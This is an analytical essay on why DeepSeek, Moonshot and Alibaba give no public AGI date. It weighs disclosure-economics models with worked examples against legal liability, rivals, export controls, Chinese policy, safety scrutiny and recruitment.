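None of the three companies appears to have publicly refused to give a date for AGI or explained why it gives none. Any account of their reasons is therefore inferred from what their leaders said, whom they were addressing, and what they were willing to give dates for instead.

### No estimate, a withheld estimate, or no question

A company may give no date because it has no estimate, because it keeps its estimate private, or because nobody has asked. The last reason may apply to Wu, who presented his path to ASI in conference speeches, where speakers choose their own subjects. There is no sign that anyone has asked him to name a year. Reporters did ask Yang in November 2024, and he gave no estimate. He has since come to doubt that AGI has an end point, which would leave him no single event to put a date on.

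Liang's case is the best documented. In Gelonghui's transcript of the May 2026 meeting, investors asked him about timing three times. One wanted a timeline for a breakthrough in continual learning, and another asked when someone would solve it. He answered both by describing the state of the research. The third question was about AGI itself, and he answered with a forecast about catching up. He never said that he had an estimate but was withholding it.

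DeepSeek may have no company estimate. Liang told the investors that the company's vision had never been written down, that employees probably understood it in different ways, and that he could push through only what his colleagues already agreed on. Employees could therefore have their own estimates without the company having an official one. One remark suggests that Liang has some schedule in mind. He said that as long as the team stayed together, other problems would make DeepSeek a year late at most. Being late implies an expected date, but people often talk this way without one, and the transcript is garbled at that point.

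### When silence counts as bad news

Two economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that under certain conditions investors can use a company's silence to infer what it is withholding.

Suppose five firms are worth 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Each firm knows its own worth and can prove it for free, while investors know only the list of five values. If a firm stays silent, investors pay the average worth of all the silent firms for it.

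| Firms still silent | Price of a silent firm | Best silent firm, which gains by speaking |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 8, 6, 4, 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4, 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | None |

Each time the most valuable silent firm discloses its value, the market price of the firms still silent falls, which gives the next most valuable one a reason to disclose too. Economists call this unravelling. The least valuable firm gains nothing by disclosing, but once every other firm has done so, investors can infer its value from its silence.

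Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as the help it gives rivals. If disclosure costs 3.5, the firm worth 10 nets 6.5 by disclosing, more than the 6 it would get if all five stayed silent. The firm worth 8 would net only 4.5, less than the 5 investors pay for a silent firm once the top firm has disclosed, so it stays silent along with the other three. A silent firm could therefore be the second best of the five.

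With these numbers, the result also depends on what investors expect. If they expected the firm worth 8 to disclose, they would pay only 4 for a silent firm (the average of 6, 4 and 2), so the firm worth 8 would do better to disclose and net 4.5. The same firm with the same costs can therefore disclose in one market and stay silent in another. This may partly explain the difference between American and Chinese AI companies. American executives give dates so often that people would notice if one declined, while it is normal for a Chinese founder to give no date.

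Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the assumption that every firm has something to disclose. Suppose disclosure is free again, but each firm has only an even chance of knowing its own worth. The silent group then contains all the firms that know nothing, which are half the total and worth 6 on average, and those that know they are worth 4 or 2, which are a tenth of the total each. Investors should pay

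(0.5 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 2) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 5.1

for a silent firm. Any firm that knows it is worth 6 or more speaks up, because the truth gets it a better price. Firms that know they are worth 4 or 2 can now pass for firms that know nothing. Five out of seven silent firms really are ignorant, so it would be a mistake to treat silence as proof of bad news.

Dye's version fits AGI dates better than the original does, since investors can't be sure that Liang or Yang has an estimate to disclose. But it still assumes that a firm can prove what it discloses. That holds for a company's cash, which accountants can check, but not for a founder's claim to expect AGI in 2031. Nobody can check whether the founder is sincere, and even a sincere estimate could be badly wrong.

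### Dates as cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who can say anything to a listener who can't check it. In this model, some information can still get through, but only in coarse categories, which become less useful as the speaker's interests move away from the listener's.

For an invented example, take a founder whose honest estimate for AGI is equally likely to be any number of years from 0 to 20. He would like investors to believe that AGI is *b* years closer than he thinks. If he can say only "soon" or "later", investors will take each word to mean the middle of the range it covers. For the words to be credible, a founder whose estimate falls exactly on the boundary must not care which one he uses. That puts the boundary at

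10 + 2*b* years.

If *b* is 2, the boundary is 14 years. "Soon" covers 0 to 14, so investors take it to mean 7, and "later" covers 14 to 20, so they take it to mean 17. A founder whose estimate is 14 would like them to believe 12, which is halfway between 7 and 17. If he named a precise year instead, investors would correct for the exaggeration, and he would have a reason to exaggerate more. When *b* reaches 5, the boundary reaches 20, so every founder says "soon" and investors learn nothing from the word.

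This model fits AGI dates better than the others do. Liang's "in our lifetimes" and Wu's "far in the future" are about as precise as it predicts. Wu's phrase is also more believable than "soon" would have been, because a company that sells computing power for AI has little to gain from making superintelligence sound remote.

Listeners seem to discount such claims. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had already arrived, the market didn't care, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that the heads of AI companies have strong reasons to give the shortest timelines they can. The commenter likened listening to them to listening to cryptocurrency executives on the future of cryptocurrency.

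A company's statements about AGI carry more weight if people can check them later and remember who was wrong. Checking them requires a definition of AGI as well as a date. At the Shanghai Forum, a conference at Fudan University, a speaker from a model developer said the company had defined AGI from its first day, four years earlier, and set out levels from L1 to L5. A company with levels like these could commit to reaching L4 by a certain year.

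We therefore shouldn't treat a missing AGI date like missing financial accounts. Verrecchia's model applies better to research results, which a company can demonstrate and a rival can copy. If DeepSeek had a working method for continual learning, it could prove this to investors, and hiding it would involve a trade-off.

### What Liang was willing to date

Liang was not reluctant to talk about time in general. Gelonghui's transcript contains several dates that he offered at the same meeting.

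| Subject | Liang's answer in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's next release | Around the end of June |
| Starting to train a model that uses about 150 billion parameters at a time | The end of 2026, on an optimistic view |
| Proof that software for Chinese AI chips works well | Within a year |
| An end to the shortage of Chinese chips | Perhaps within five years, but probably not before 2029 |
| A working method for continual learning | No date |
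| AGI | No date |

He gave dates for the things he could see how to achieve. Building a larger model mainly takes chips and preparation, while continual learning still needs an idea that nobody has had. He also told investors that discussing product plans at any point in the previous three years would have been a waste of time, because so little of the future was foreseeable. We would expect this pattern if he is genuinely uncertain.

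The setting strengthens that interpretation. Liang was asking for money, so he had a reason to give an early date, and he talked openly about more delicate matters. ChinaTalk points out that he said DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", an awkward admission for a company that American officials watch closely. It would be strange to admit that but withhold a guess about AGI out of caution.

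Uncertainty can't fully explain why a company gives no date, because other people are just as uncertain and give dates anyway. In April 2026, a month before Liang's meeting, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind named continual learning, long-term reasoning and memory as unsolved problems and still put AGI at around 2030, according to Toby's Guide's *Demis Hassabis* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also gave a range of years, though he withheld the method. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical post about one of his interviews, complains that leading figures in AI spend little time on how anyone will build AGI and a lot on what life will be like afterwards. Liang, by contrast, told investors which steps he thinks lead to AGI but gave no years.

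Liang offered a range in 2024, when he knew less about the route than he says he does now. Uncertainty explains why he doesn't name a single year, but not why he no longer gives a range such as "five to 15 years", which would have carried almost no risk for him. He may have become warier now that far more people are listening, or he may have thought that investors only cared about the question on Chinese competitors.

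### Legal liability

A company that misses a public forecast risks a lawsuit from shareholders, and the risk is greatest when it first sells shares to the public. In Hong Kong, directors can face civil and criminal liability for untrue statements in a prospectus. The stock exchange also requires accountants to report on any profit forecast in the prospectus, which they couldn't usefully do for an AGI date. A 1995 US law protects many forecasts by listed companies if the forecasts include meaningful warnings, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings.

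Liability doesn't seem to be the main reason for silence, because Alibaba, the only listed company of the three, isn't careful with every kind of forecast. Wu announced a revenue target for 2031 and a data-centre target for 2032, then said eight weeks later that he might lower the data-centre target. Investors can measure both, so missing either would be a much easier basis for a lawsuit than missing a date for superintelligence. The law encourages caution such as his warning that he might lower the target and his description of ASI as far away, but it doesn't explain why he gave firm numbers for data centres and no range for AGI.

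Liability explains even less about DeepSeek and Moonshot so far, because both are private companies. It could matter more soon, since Moonshot plans to go public in early 2027 and DeepSeek is preparing for a possible listing the same year, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). Their lawyers will probably advise them to describe AGI as a goal and to list the ways they might fail to reach it.

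Zhipu and MiniMax have already gone public, raising more than $1 billion between them in January 2026, as Bloomberg reported. MiniMax's shares more than doubled on their first day. Zhipu also wants to spend money from a later domestic listing on AGI. A regulator can check how a company spends the proceeds of a share sale, so a prospectus can include this kind of commitment, but not a date for AGI. Two days after Zhipu's shares began trading, its founder, Tang Jie, told a public meeting that the gap with America might be widening. Fear of shareholders evidently didn't stop him from talking about the future, though the law, if anything, makes a pessimistic remark like his safer than an optimistic one.

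Anthropic will provide a better test of whether liability keeps companies from giving dates. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that powerful AI was probably two to three years away, and the company had gone public by November 2026. If he keeps giving dates as the head of a listed company, liability will look like a weak reason for anyone else's silence. It will look like a stronger one if he stops, though he could also stop because the earlier date is approaching.

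### Rivals and American officials

A company may give no date so that it never has to explain a revision, which could reveal useful information to competitors. If DeepSeek moved its AGI estimate from 2035 to 2028 in a single month, other developers would suspect a breakthrough and start looking for it. The date alone would help them very little, because a rival that heard "AGI in 2031" from DeepSeek wouldn't know what to build.

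Fear of helping rivals explains DeepSeek's case poorly. Liang said that he would help even competitors such as Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot to reproduce DeepSeek's published work, and would explain how if they got stuck, so he has little reason to keep a forecast secret. He thinks time and cost are the only lasting differences between model developers, so a lead of a few months would be valuable to him. But he had just told the investors that no method for continual learning worked yet, so rivals could have deduced little more from a date. Fear of rivals is more plausible at Alibaba, which keeps its best new models closed, though Wu published the size of its planned data centres.

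American officials are a more serious concern for companies that depend on Nvidia's chips. If a Chinese founder promised AGI by 2029, people in Washington who wanted tighter export rules could quote him. But Liang and Yang both gave dates in 2024, when the chip restrictions were already in force, which suggests that this concern isn't the main reason for giving no date.

Their companies were much less prominent then, so the danger may have grown since. But they later attracted attention in Washington after releasing their models. *Quem é Yang Zhilin* (2026), a Brazilian profile in Exame, says that the announcement of Kimi K3 caught even Donald Trump's attention, and the White House made its distillation accusation within a week of the launch. Moonshot had given no new date for AGI, but it had released a strong model, which it could hardly keep secret while selling access to it.

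At DeepSeek's meeting, the host specifically asked investors not to share the number of chips the company had. That request is the clearest sign of what DeepSeek considers sensitive. A chip count could help American officials find out how the company gets its hardware, so export controls explain secrecy about chips much better than silence about AGI.

### Chinese policy

Chinese executives have good reason to be careful about what they say in public. Afra Wang describes how regulators fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion after it listed in New York, and how they destroyed much of the private tutoring industry almost overnight. The founder of Meituan drew official scrutiny for posting a Tang dynasty poem that readers took as criticism of the state.

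Despite this history, AGI is discussed publicly in China. In April 2023 the Politburo, which leads the Communist Party, called for attention to the development of general AI. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose" AI, so the Politburo may have had ordinary chatbots in mind. Shanghai's 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference held a plenary session on AGI, where the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton appeared with the head of a leading Shanghai laboratory, according to the Shanghai government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025). Tsinghua University, a state institution, helped to organise the January 2026 AGI-Next summit, where Tang spoke. Dates aren't forbidden either, since Kai-Fu Lee gave one at a conference in 2024.

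Policy probably affects what companies emphasise. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets dated targets for adoption, calling for AI devices and agents to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The analyst Matt Sheehan, quoted by Wang, says the plan puts relatively little emphasis on frontier AI and focuses on what "the AI of today-ish" can do for the party's economic, social and political goals. A company that wants official support can therefore offer dates for data centres and factories, as Wu did. A date for AGI would win it little extra favour.

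Wang also describes what she calls an AGI "faith gap" in China, where people talk about AGI constantly but don't believe in it. If she is right, a founder who gave a date could expect little interest from his audience. The incentives would then be weak on both sides. That would be enough to explain why so few Chinese companies give dates, with no need to assume that the government wants them to stay quiet. It doesn't account for Liang, who by every sign believes in AGI.

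### Safety scrutiny

A company that predicts AGI within three years invites questions about how it will control the system. Moonshot would have had trouble answering them in 2025. *Kimi OK Computer*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, a survey of agent products hosted by MIT, covers the agent that Moonshot released that September. The agent can use more than 20 tools, including a web browser and a programming terminal, and work for tens of minutes at a time. The researchers found no published safety framework, no safety test results, no outside testing and no programme for reporting vulnerabilities.

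There is little evidence that Moonshot keeps silent about AGI to avoid uncomfortable questions, though silence could help it do so. A company with about 300 employees may publish few safety documents because it would rather spend the time on models. "None found" means only that the researchers found nothing public, and Moonshot may run tests that it doesn't publish. If Yang were trying to escape scrutiny, we would expect him to avoid the dangers of AI as a subject, but he didn't when an interviewer raised it.

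OpenAI and Anthropic publish both AGI dates and safety frameworks, but this doesn't settle whether a company has to prepare for AGI before it can give a date. Legislators, journalists and their own employees would demand safety frameworks from these companies even if they never mentioned a year. Moonshot would be a more informative case if it published a framework before its listing. If it then also started to predict when particular abilities will arrive, the safety explanation would be more plausible than it is now.

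### What a date could gain

Companies usually announce a date to attract investors, who may pay more for a company that seems close to AGI or superintelligence. The three companies don't seem to need a date for this. DeepSeek's investors put in money although Liang had given them no date, and Alibaba's shares rose after speeches that didn't include one. In both cases, investors could see current products and revenue, which may have persuaded them more than any forecast would have.

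Recruitment is a better reason to talk about AGI. Liang told the investors that the vision of AGI brings together more talented people than a commercial goal can, and that many employees would stay even with fewer share options because they want to work somewhere that could achieve it. The goal has this effect without a deadline, and a deadline might even be harmful, because people who joined to build AGI by 2029 would have a reason to leave in 2030. Liang calls a stable team the one thing DeepSeek can't do without, so the wish to keep staff may explain why he gives no date better than anything to do with American officials, although he has never said so.

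Customers have the least use for an AGI date. A bank choosing a model wants to know what the model can do now, what it costs and when the next version comes out. Liang gave investors a release schedule of one version every two or three months, and Wu told cloud customers how much capacity he planned to build. Either is more useful to a buyer than an AGI date, which might even persuade some customers to wait.

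American companies have similar customers and still give dates. OpenAI has set one for an automated AI researcher, which can help its staff work towards a common deadline. But executives' dates can change quickly. In the autumn of 2024, Hassabis said AGI could come in as little as ten years, or about 2034. By January 2025, he thought it was probably three to five years away, between 2028 and 2030. A Chinese founder might reasonably conclude that giving a date brings some press coverage but that the date then has to be revised.

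An interviewer could learn more by asking a founder for a probability, such as how likely it is that by the end of 2029 a model will learn an office job in two months, as a new employee does. Even Yang could answer this, because the question is about one ability. A founder with no estimate could say so, or give a range as wide as 10% to 70%. One who wanted to keep an estimate private would have to decline, which no founder has yet done on the record.
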